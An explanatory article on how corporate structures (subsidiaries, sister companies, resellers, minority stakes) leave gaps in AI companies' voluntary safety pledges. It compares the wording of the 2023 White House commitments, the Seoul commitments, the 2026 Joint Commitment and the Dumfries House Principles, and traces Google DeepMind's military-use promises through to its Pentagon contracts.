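# How corporate structure lets AI companies avoid their own voluntary safety commitments

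## Corporate groups and voluntary AI commitments

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise about safety that no law required the company to make. Since 2023, most of the large AI developers have made several, such as promises to test new models for dangerous abilities before release and to guard them against theft. Each promise is made in the name of a legal entity, called the signatory. The signatory is usually part of a corporate group (a parent company and all the companies it controls), which also has partners, resellers and part-owned start-ups. Whether a promise covers any of these other companies depends on its wording, which often leaves this unclear.

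### One business, many legal persons

A company is a separate legal person. It can own property, sign contracts and go to court, and it owes its own debts. Its shareholders normally risk only the money they put in. This rule, called limited liability, also applies when the shareholder is another company. A business that wants to try something risky, or to operate abroad, can therefore set up a separate company and keep any losses there. Courts disregard the separation only in exceptional cases.

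A company that controls another is its parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. Two subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies. Alphabet, for example, is the parent of both Google and the self-driving car firm Waymo, so Google and Waymo are sisters. A company's affiliates are the companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A joint venture is a company that two or more owners jointly set up and run. A minority stake is a shareholding too small to give control by itself. Most such arrangements exist for ordinary reasons, such as tax, local licensing or an old acquisition that was never merged into the buyer, so a complicated group is not in itself a sign that anyone is evading obligations.

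Control is the power to direct another company's decisions, usually through a majority of votes but sometimes through a contract or other means. The boundary is unclear. In a commentary on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the law firm Macfarlanes describes three levels in UK merger law: legal control, de facto control and, lowest, "material influence". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Google has a seemingly similar alliance with Anthropic, which it has invested in and supplies with computing power, but the CMA found no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. Another law firm, Weil, attributes that finding mainly to the non-exclusive supply and distribution agreements. If Microsoft or Google made a safety promise that covered "companies we control", it would probably not extend to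 OpenAI or Anthropic, respectively.

### Three forms of commitment

Joint pledges to governments get the most attention. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies signed them that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. A partly different group of sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Several more pledges followed in late 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. The accord calls for internal controls, staff with the authority to run them, outside assessment and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers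 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In November, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems, in a text that the French safety group CeSIA criticised as toothless. The newest pledge, from December, is a list of ten "Dumfries House Principles". Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

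The signatories differ from pledge to pledge. Microsoft signed in November and December but not in September, although it sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. It is also not always clear which legal entity has signed. Duball names xAI as a party to the September accord, but *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, says Elon Musk signed as founder of a company whose name translates as SpaceX AI. The same report says Sundar Pichai signed as chief executive of Google; he also runs Alphabet. Readers cannot tell from such accounts whether any other company in Musk's group, or Alphabet, has promised anything.

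The second form is a company's own safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known. The company writes and can revise the framework alone. The two forms overlap because such frameworks are the core of what companies promised in Seoul.

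The third form is the usage policy, a seller's rules for what customers may do with its models, typically a list of forbidden uses. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for published lists of inappropriate uses at the sixteen White House signatories and found one at every company except Apple. A usage policy restrains the customer, and the seller promises, mostly by implication, to enforce it.

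### The boundary of a promise

Each of these promises applies only to certain companies, models and activities. Suppose a company promises that outside experts will examine each of its new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before release. A subsidiary that has promised nothing then trains such a model and releases it unexamined. On a literal reading, the parent has kept its promise. The public faces the same danger as if the parent had released the model, and the profits go to the same owners.

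Subsidiaries are the simplest case, but activity can also move outside a company's commitment when a partner sells the model on other terms or when engineers leave for a company with different rules. In each case, the company has not formally broken its promise. This can happen unintentionally, since whoever drafted the promise may not have considered affiliates. Conversely, a group may apply its safety rules in every subsidiary without having said so publicly.

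How much this matters depends on how often it happens. The evidence on that falls into three grades, which differ greatly in strength.

- **Documented:** records show that someone used the gap, meaning that the conduct really did go on outside the boundary. Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, published its own frontier safety policy in 2023. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft then hired almost all of Inflection's team, who could carry on with the start-up's product plans inside Microsoft.
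- **Alleged:** a party or a source says that someone used the gap. A former employee might claim, for example, that a parent released a model through a subsidiary to skip a test, while the parent denies it.
- **Possible:** the gap is merely open in the text. The September 2023 version of the White House commitments measures new models against the best one "produced by the company making the commitment", which leaves the models of a sister company unaddressed.

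None of the grades establishes motive. In the Inflection case, the records show that the work moved to Microsoft, but not that anyone wanted to avoid a commitment or that Microsoft, which had signed the same White House commitments, handled the work less safely.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked whether each of the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had kept its promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase taken from the original text. For example, they split the commitment on outside reporting of flaws into whether the company had set up a bounty or prize for reporting weaknesses and whether an existing bounty programme covered its AI systems. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team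 settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording, since it is hard to say, for example, what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. It does not prove that the company broke the commitment, especially since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything.

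Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in their October 2025 abstract and 53.3% in the results section of their conference paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

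The headline average for the security of model weights, the values a model learns in training, was 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Some of the low scores may reflect justified silence, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps thieves. The average also depends on how Palantir is scored, because as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models. The 17% counts Palantir as a zero, but Wang and colleagues' detailed tables give it all three weight-security points by default, which raises the average to 22.9%.

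Under that default, a signatory can pass the indicators about an activity it does not carry out. Fourteen companies got full marks on watermarking and labelling AI-made audio and images, the best result for any commitment, many of them because their main models produce neither. By the same logic, a signatory that moved its image generator into a sister company could get full marks because it no longer had one. There is no sign that any signatory has done this.

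Wang and colleagues give no rule for which companies in a corporate group count towards the signatory's score. Their automated search inserted the company's name into a fixed question about what it had done since 2023. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at only one flagship model per company, such as Gemini 1.0 for Google and Phi-4 for Microsoft. They acknowledge that the commitments may also cover other models.

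In practice, the scorers treated affiliates and partners unevenly. They credited Google for SynthID, a watermarking tool from its research laboratory Google DeepMind, and Amazon for the way its cloud subsidiary protects model weights. For Microsoft, whether they counted OpenAI's models depended on the indicator. They set aside the OpenAI models Microsoft sells on Azure when assessing whether it shared safety information with governments, and considered only Microsoft's own. But they awarded Microsoft the point for offering a tool to recognise AI-made content because of an Azure tool that inspects images from DALL-E, an OpenAI model.

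Each of these choices is defensible alone, but together they favour the signatory, because the scorers also decided not to deduct points for contradictory behaviour. Meta kept its point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under that rule, a subsidiary's good work can raise the parent's score, but its neglect can hardly lower it.

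Inflection is the hardest test of the method. It scored 36.7%, or eleven indicators. It earned four of those points by default, because its models make no audio or images, and another four based entirely on documents from 2023. One of the points based on 2023 documents is for giving its safety team real authority, which only Google also earned. But Microsoft announced its hiring of Inflection's staff on 19 March 2024, nine months before the cut-off. The CMA gives no breakdown by team, so it is unclear whether the safety staff were among those who left. Either way, Inflection is scored as a going concern, and the justifications for its score never mention the deal. An earlier hint came in 2024, when Inflection was the only one of the seven original signatories that did not reply to a journalist at MIT Technology Review who asked how they were honouring their commitments.

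The CMA examined the same events using a different unit of analysis. It defines an "enterprise" as the activities of a business, or part of them, rather than as a legal entity, and a group of employees with their know-how can be enough. On that basis, it found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's capacity to develop models and chatbots. It also treated OpenAI's products as part of Microsoft's activities because of the influence that came with Microsoft's investment. The CMA was assessing competition, so its findings are not a verdict on safety. However, it defined its unit by the work being done, whereas the scoring study used the company named on the pledge.

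A score given to a single signatory does not cover models trained by an affiliate outside the pledge, or customers who buy through a reseller with looser rules. The signatory's score stays the same, and can even improve if it handled the activity badly before moving it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, that very large technology companies may do well in one part of the business while slipping in another. They propose tailoring commitments to a particular company or to a role in the supply chain, such as developing models. A commitment for all model developers would at least cover a subsidiary that develops a model, provided that the subsidiary, or someone with the power to bind it, had signed.

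## Which companies, models and activities the pledges cover

What a pledge covers depends on how it words three things: who promises, about which models, and for which activities. Besides training and releasing a model, a company can host one (run it on its own computers for other firms' customers), sell access to it, or invest in the start-up that made it. The joint pledges deal almost entirely with training and release. The gaps described below are in the pledges' wording, so they count only as possible gaps.

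### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign the White House's voluntary commitments, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed a revised text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, that September. The revised text attributes each promise to "companies making this commitment" but does not define "company" or mention subsidiaries or affiliates.

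Five of the eight commitments in the September text apply only to generative models that are more powerful overall than the best one "produced by the company making the commitment". These five are promises to test models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-made audio and images, and publish reports on what a model can and cannot do. The other three, on sharing information, researching social risks and building AI that helps with society's problems, have no such limit.

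The July version had compared new models with the industry's frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September change probably widened the pledge for the companies that signed then. A company whose models trailed GPT-4 would have had almost nothing to test under the July wording, but the September wording required it to test each new model that beat its own best. The change also made the pledge depend on what counts as "the company", which had mattered less when every company's models were compared with GPT-4.

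The word "current" in the same clause is also ambiguous, because the text gives no date. If the threshold rises with each release, a company never has to test a smaller model, or a specialised one for biology, that is less capable overall than its flagship. If the threshold is still at its September 2023 level, the clause now covers nearly every new model.

Another oddity is that the clause specifies who produced the baseline but not who produced the model being compared with it. Read literally, it could oblige a cloud company with weak models of its own to test the stronger models it hosts for others. Probably nobody meant this, since the rest of the text is plainly about a company's own releases.

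The testing duty applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope", and the reporting duty applies to significant public releases. The White House likewise presented the pledge in July as a way to make sure that AI products are safe before release, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Neither duty applies to a model that a company uses only internally or supplies privately to a single customer.

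The security promise applies earlier, since it protects weights that the company has not released. However, each company promised a programme against insider threats in line with the protection it gives its own most valuable trade secrets, so the promise requires little of a company that protects those secrets poorly.

The text does not mention hosting, reselling or investing. The preamble states that different actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, but the text gives hosts and investors no duties of their own.

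### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to assess and manage the risks of their frontier models when developing and deploying them, starting before or during training if appropriate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Because the Seoul pledge covers training, it applies earlier in a model's development than the White House pledge. The companies defined frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, whoever had made them, so the definition does not change when a corporate group moves a model from one subsidiary to another.

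The pledge's weak point is that signatories promised to manage the risks of "their" models, with no rule for whether a subsidiary's model counts. The signatories also didn't all sign at the same corporate level. Samsung Electronics is one company in a large group, while Google and Amazon signed under names that the public uses for the whole business.

The Seoul pledge left much of its scope to the safety framework each signatory promised to publish. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original signatories and twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research non-profit METR.

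The table shows how seven of these frameworks, in their December 2025 versions, identify the company and its models. The wording comes from the passages METR quotes on capability thresholds, which are the levels of dangerous ability at which a company must add safeguards. All seven frameworks set conditions for halting release, and the table also shows whether METR found conditions for halting development.

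| Company | Framework | Who acts | Which models | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | "we" | "frontier AI models or systems" | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | "we" | "a model" | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | "the development team" | "an Amazon frontier model" | No |
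| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | "we" | "a frontier AI" | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | "we" | "models", "covered systems" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | "we" | "a model" | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | "xAI" | "its AI models" | No |

None of these seven passages mentions affiliates, acquired companies or models that the company hosts for others. This is only weak evidence that the full frameworks omit them, since a company is unlikely to define its corporate group in a passage about weapons and cyberattacks. But the passages do show that the scope of the pledges depends heavily on the word "we" and on brand names.

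The clearest case is Google, which signed the pledge in Seoul, although the framework belongs to its laboratory, Google DeepMind. If "we" in the framework means the laboratory, a frontier model trained elsewhere in Alphabet would not be covered. If it means Google, a model trained elsewhere in Google would be covered, but one from a sister company such as Waymo still might not be.

Amazon's wording avoids part of this problem. "An Amazon frontier model" most naturally means any model that carries the Amazon name, whichever subsidiary trained it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a model from a start-up that Amazon buys and keeps running under its old name. It almost certainly excludes other developers' models that Amazon sells through its cloud.

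xAI's framework is looser in a different respect. It outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so even for models that are clearly its own, the company has left itself a choice.

These frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework for "the large frontier developer's frontier models". The possessive raises the same difficulty as in the Seoul pledges, although the law, unlike the pledges, defines affiliates.

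The law may also affect the 2023 White House commitments. The companies intended those to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and did not specify whose regulations. A signatory could now argue that some of its commitments have lapsed. Others could reply that one state's law does not cover enough of the same issues.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

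Six companies agreed to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed an executive order about AI the same day. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) explains that the two documents are separate and that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The order does not turn the companies' promises into law.

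The accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, opens with a shared belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The meaning of "own" is obvious for a stand-alone laboratory, but in a corporate group it could mean technology that a company developed, holds the rights to, or sells under its name. One subsidiary might train a model while the parent holds the rights and a sister company sells it under its own brand. Each could then claim that one of the others is responsible. The phrase is also hard to apply to a company that takes another developer's model and trains it further.

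The sentence expresses a belief, though, and the actual duties come in the four "layers" that follow:

- **Internal controls:** each company is to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", in the wording quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into systems.
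- **An internal team:** it checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator:** it assesses the same controls independently.
- **A committee of the board:** independent directors receive reports from all of the above.

On activities, this is an improvement on 2023. The duty to monitor begins in training and does not depend on a public release, so it covers models that a company keeps for internal use. A commercial gap remains because the quoted duties concern a company's own models and do not cover the models it hosts for others or the start-ups it funds. Google, for example, signed as a developer, but it also runs a cloud business and invests in Anthropic. Its promises about its own models do not extend to Anthropic's. This gap is harmless because Anthropic has signed too, but it would matter for a start-up that had signed nothing.

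#### Which board?

The fourth layer works only if the signatory has a board with independent directors. Meta and Nvidia, as listed companies, have one, but a wholly owned subsidiary often does not. The parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, frequently from its own managers, and can replace them at will, so a committee of these directors could not be independent in any useful sense. Some subsidiaries have no board at all. Delaware law allows limited liability companies, such as Google, to operate without one.

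It therefore matters whether Google or its parent, Alphabet, signed, and the reports differ. Free Press Journal and Duball list Google, but Tom's Hardware lists Alphabet beside Sundar Pichai's name. If Alphabet signed, the committee would consist of Alphabet's independent directors, whose authority extends to every subsidiary, and "its models" would more easily include models from Google's sister companies. If only Google signed, it would have to create a suitable board or use Alphabet's. Using Alphabet's seems much more likely and is probably better for safety. But a parent company's board also supervises many other businesses, and its members might hear about a laboratory's problems only secondhand.

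It is even harder to tell which of Elon Musk's companies is the signatory, because SpaceX is now a candidate alongside xAI and SpaceXAI. When the White House's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December, the government's list named SpaceX, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That list is the best available evidence of which company the government now holds to the promise. If the list is correct, SpaceX's directors, who oversee rockets and satellites, will also receive the reports on AI models.

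At the December meeting, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the January deadline, each company also "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review its compliance. "Will aim" is weaker than a firm commitment. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Once the companies name the committee members, outsiders will be able to see which company's board they sit on.

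#### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six, although both signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, and both have published their own frameworks for frontier models. No public account suggests that either refused to join. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg calls the accord a start and something "the whole industry could come to", so others may still join.

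Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord, so they have not promised the external auditor or the board committee for the models they train themselves. They also sell signatories' models: Microsoft sells OpenAI's and Amazon sells Anthropic's. These remain OpenAI's and Anthropic's models wherever customers use them, so on a natural reading the developers' duty to monitor "deployment" still applies when the models run in another company's cloud. But the cloud companies have not promised under the accord to help, and a developer can monitor only what its host lets it see. When the same cloud company sells a model from a developer that has not signed, neither the developer nor the seller has promised anything under the accord.

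### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are the newest of the texts, with the widest reach and the least force. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts talks on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026, after a summit that King Charles held in September. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as principles for "building and using" AI, which would include customers and resellers as well as developers. They state, among other things, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, that caution at the frontier is common sense, that humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and that anyone with power over the technology should be accountable for it.

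It is doubtful that any company has made even a voluntary pledge to follow the principles. LaCasse relies on the BBC for the names of the signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no list of signatories and no way to enforce the principles. Other accounts fit Faisal's better. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. Constantin relays Ditchley's statement that people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon worked on the text, but helping to draft it did not commit their employers to it.

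Ditchley also said the principles were not meant as regulation. They set out values and limits that companies and governments can use to judge their own choices. Used this way, they could apply to an entire corporate group, since a critic can ask whether any company's power over AI is accountable. But they include no test for deciding whether a particular company has failed to meet them.

### One invented group under each pledge

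An invented group makes it easier to compare the pledges. Its members, and the two outside companies it deals with, are these:

- **P**, the parent, is a listed company that trains no models itself.
- **L**, the lab, belongs wholly to P and trains the group's frontier models.
- **C**, the cloud seller, also belongs wholly to P. It sells access to the models of L and of outside developers, and has begun to train a model of its own.
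- **V**, the venture fund, is under P's control and invests in AI start-ups.
- **S** is a start-up that trains frontier models. V holds 20% of its shares and has no other power over it.
- **R** is an outside company that licenses L's model and builds it into its own products.

Suppose that P alone signs each pledge. The table shows whom the wording then binds.

| | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
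|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | Yes, but it has no models to test | Yes, and it must publish a framework | Yes, and the committee sits on its board |
| **L** | Only if "the company" includes subsidiaries | Only if "their" models include a subsidiary's; P's framework can settle this | Probably, if L's models are P's "own technology" |
| **C** | As for L, but only for its own model | As for L, but only for its own model | As for L, but only for its own model |
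| **V** | No duty for investors | No duty for investors | No duty for investors |
| **S** | No | No | No |
| **R** | No | No | No, but P's duty to monitor L's model may continue |

The Dumfries House Principles have no column because they would bind none of the six, though all six could adopt them.

People ordinarily use P's name to mean the whole business, and a minister who announced that P had signed would surely expect L to test its models. A court is unlikely to rule on the point, so in practice the public's understanding may matter more than the strict legal one. But when P announces the pledge, it can let people assume that the whole business is covered, and if something later goes wrong at L, it can argue that the pledge binds only P itself.

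Now suppose that L signs instead. The pledges would clearly cover L's models. But L cannot make promises for its parent or its sister company, so none of the three pledges would cover C's new model or any model that P trains in a new subsidiary. Under the Joint Commitment, the committee would sit on L's board, and P could remove the committee's members if it disliked their conclusions. The safest arrangement would be for P to sign and to state that it is signing for every company it controls.

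Even that would not work well with the White House wording of September 2023, because extending the promise to more companies would reduce the number of models it covers. Suppose models could be scored for overall power, L's best model scores 70, C's best scores 40, and C now releases one that scores 60. If C had signed for itself, the new model would be in scope because it scores above 40. If P signed for the whole group, "the company" would include L, so the threshold would be 70 and nobody would have promised to test C's model. The drafters could avoid this by measuring against a fixed level of ability, or by measuring each subsidiary's models against that subsidiary's own best.

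V, S and R are outside the pledges for different reasons. P controls V, so a promise for the whole group would include V. It would not require V to do anything, though, because none of the three pledges gives investors a duty. A pledge would need to add one, such as funding only start-ups that have a safety framework. S has models to test, but V owns only 20% of its shares and cannot order it to test them. S would have to sign a pledge itself or agree to testing in its investment agreement. R is outside the group but has a licence from L. L could write safety terms into that licence, but none of the pledges clearly requires it to.

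If P buys the remaining 80% of S, S becomes a subsidiary, and a promise for the whole group would cover it from that day. The White House testing duty applies only to new releases, so P would not have to test models S had already released, however little S had tested them. The Joint Commitment would do better, because its duty to monitor deployed models would apply to S's existing models as soon as they counted as P's own. However, the quoted text includes no grace period for bringing them up to standard and does not define when they become P's.

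## Subsidiaries, sister companies and reorganisations

A company may do what its sister company promised not to do, or a reorganisation may leave it unclear who is still bound by the promise. Google, Elon Musk's companies and Amazon have each faced questions about this. The evidence is much better for Google than for the other two.

### How the technology leaves the promise behind

In the invented group described earlier, P is the parent, L is the lab and C is the cloud seller. L has promised never to do military work, but C has made no promises.

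1. L trains a model. The rights to it belong to L or to P.
2. P has C sell the model, either under a licence between L and C or simply by telling both what to do. Outsiders rarely see these arrangements.
3. C signs a contract with an army, in its own name and under its own usage policy.
4. C runs the model for the army. L keeps improving the model for all customers, so the army gets the improvements too.

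L can now truthfully say that it has no military customers, and C can truthfully say that it has broken no promise. An independent reseller would have needed L's permission at the second step, and L could have refused or written its ban into the licence. L can ask for the same clause in a licence within the group, but P controls both parties to the licence and can have them delete it. OpenAI's former ban on military use raised a similar question about Microsoft, although OpenAI was not Microsoft's subsidiary.

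Companies usually divide the work this way for practical reasons, since a cloud business has the data centres and sales staff that a lab often lacks. The arrangement can still make the safety commitment completely ineffective.

### The condition in DeepMind's sale

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson) gives the price as $600 million. TIME reported in 2024 that the lab's leaders had obtained a promise from Google that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) instead describes a pledge about military or weapons purposes. When Perrigo told Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, that he had signed a contract saying "Google wouldn't use your technology for military purposes", Hassabis defended what Google had done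 since and did not dispute that the contract existed. This exchange is the best evidence for the condition, because nobody has published its text.

Without the text, it is hard to tell how much the condition covered. Surveillance appears in only one of the two descriptions. If the wording was close to Perrigo's, the condition may have restricted only what Google itself did with the technology, and Google could argue that it didn't cover an army's use of a Google product.

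Hodson, citing a person familiar with the deal, reported that the same negotiations produced a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever that came to exist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. It is unclear whether the military condition was part of this agreement or a separate promise. If it was part of the agreement, it may never have applied to ordinary products.

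The board did not settle such questions. The Guardian reported that the public learned of the board only through a leak, and that DeepMind would not name its members or confirm that it had met. According to TIME, the board met once, and Google's company-wide AI Principles soon replaced it.

It is also unclear who could have enforced the condition. Once the sale closed, Google owned the company to which it had made the promise, and a parent can rewrite a contract with its wholly owned subsidiary whenever it likes. The staff were not parties to the agreement. The founders may have had rights of their own if they signed personally, but Hassabis has publicly supported the change of policy.

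Many of them nevertheless understood the condition as a permanent ban that covered every part of Google. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned over the Pentagon deal, describes an explicit promise that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* goes further and treats the 2026 deal as the sort of thing the condition was meant to prevent. The founders may well have intended such a ban in 2014. But the contract could have been narrower than they intended, and it probably lasted only as long as Google wanted it to.

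### Absorption into Google

For some years, DeepMind stayed separate from the rest of Google. TIME reports that DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to get more autonomy in 2021, and that Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain, in 2023. The merger made the 2014 condition even harder to apply, because it was hard to say which parts of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were "DeepMind's technology". Gemini comes from the merged lab, which includes Google Brain's researchers, who had never been part of the company that negotiated the condition.

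By then, two public promises partly overlapped. Google had published its AI Principles in 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance that violated international norms. They applied to all of Google, whichever unit held a contract. But as TIME points out, they allowed Google to sell AI to armies for other purposes.

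DeepMind made the other promise. According to Turner, the lab and its co-founders signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Providing an army with a payroll tool would therefore have broken the 2014 condition as many staff understood it, but neither of the 2018 promises.

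Meanwhile, Google Cloud was selling AI developed at DeepMind to governments and armed forces. TIME names Israel's defence ministry as a customer, under a wider contract with the Israeli government called Project Nimbus. In 2022, Google also created Google Public Sector, which ITPro's *Google aims to court US public sector with new division* describes as a subsidiary of Google LLC with its own board of directors. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in Defense One's *New Google Division Will Take Aim at Pentagon Battle-Network Contracts* (2022) that the unit would help Google add the security-cleared staff and facilities it needed to bid for Pentagon work. That is an ordinary reason to create a subsidiary, and there is no sign that Google did it to get around any promise made to DeepMind. But it did mean that the company signing defence contracts was now separate from the lab.

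### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 that objected to Google's military contracts. In the passages TIME quotes, they argued that involvement with armies and weapons makers went against DeepMind's mission statement and the AI Principles, and did not appeal to the 2014 condition. Their argument was probably stronger than one based on that condition, because the principles were public and also bound Google Cloud.

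They wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and create a body to prevent such access in future. The proposed body was meant to block military access whichever part of Google sold the technology.

Google told TIME that it complied with its AI Principles. Its spokesperson said Project Nimbus was for Israeli ministries that had agreed to Google's terms of service and usage policy, and was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory said this statement was so unspecific that it left them no better informed.

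DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms. Both statements could be true while an army used DeepMind's models, because the first was about the lab's own conduct and the second relied on Google Cloud to enforce its terms. Several Google workers had told TIME that the company could see little of what government customers did on its systems. Three months after the letter, four people with knowledge of the matter said Google had met none of the demands.

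### Google's 2025 change to its AI principles

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that Google's values had not changed but that powerful language models were now widely available. He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also saw a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought Google was the best in the world.

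Hassabis added that the principles had not changed, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 text did contain that test, but Turner is right that this was a real change, because the text also listed things Google would not do, and Google has removed that list.

Google publicly withdrew a promise that had covered the whole company, though, so the change was not an evasion through corporate structure. After February 2025, Google's own principles no longer barred its cloud business from selling AI for weapons, so it didn't need a gap between units to do so. DeepMind's 2018 pledge remained, along with whatever was left of the 2014 condition.

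### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Five months later, the Pentagon awarded a contract to Google Public Sector LLC, of Reston, Virginia. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reproduces the award record, which describes prototypes of frontier AI for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Kelly (2025), a vice-president of the subsidiary, announced that the contract had a ceiling of $200 million. In December, Google Cloud (2025) announced that more than three million civilian and military personnel would get access to its "Gemini for Government" service.

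In late April 2026, Google and the Pentagon amended the contract to allow Gemini's use on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". These networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

Under the amended terms, which Turner quotes from press reports, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance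 and that Google's did not. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee.

Google told eWeek that it was proud to be one of many companies providing AI for national security, and it took the same position in an internal memo. Nolan also reports a more practical argument that Google could make, which is that refusing such terms carried legal and business risks. Anthropic had refused them, and the Pentagon had ordered the armed forces and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

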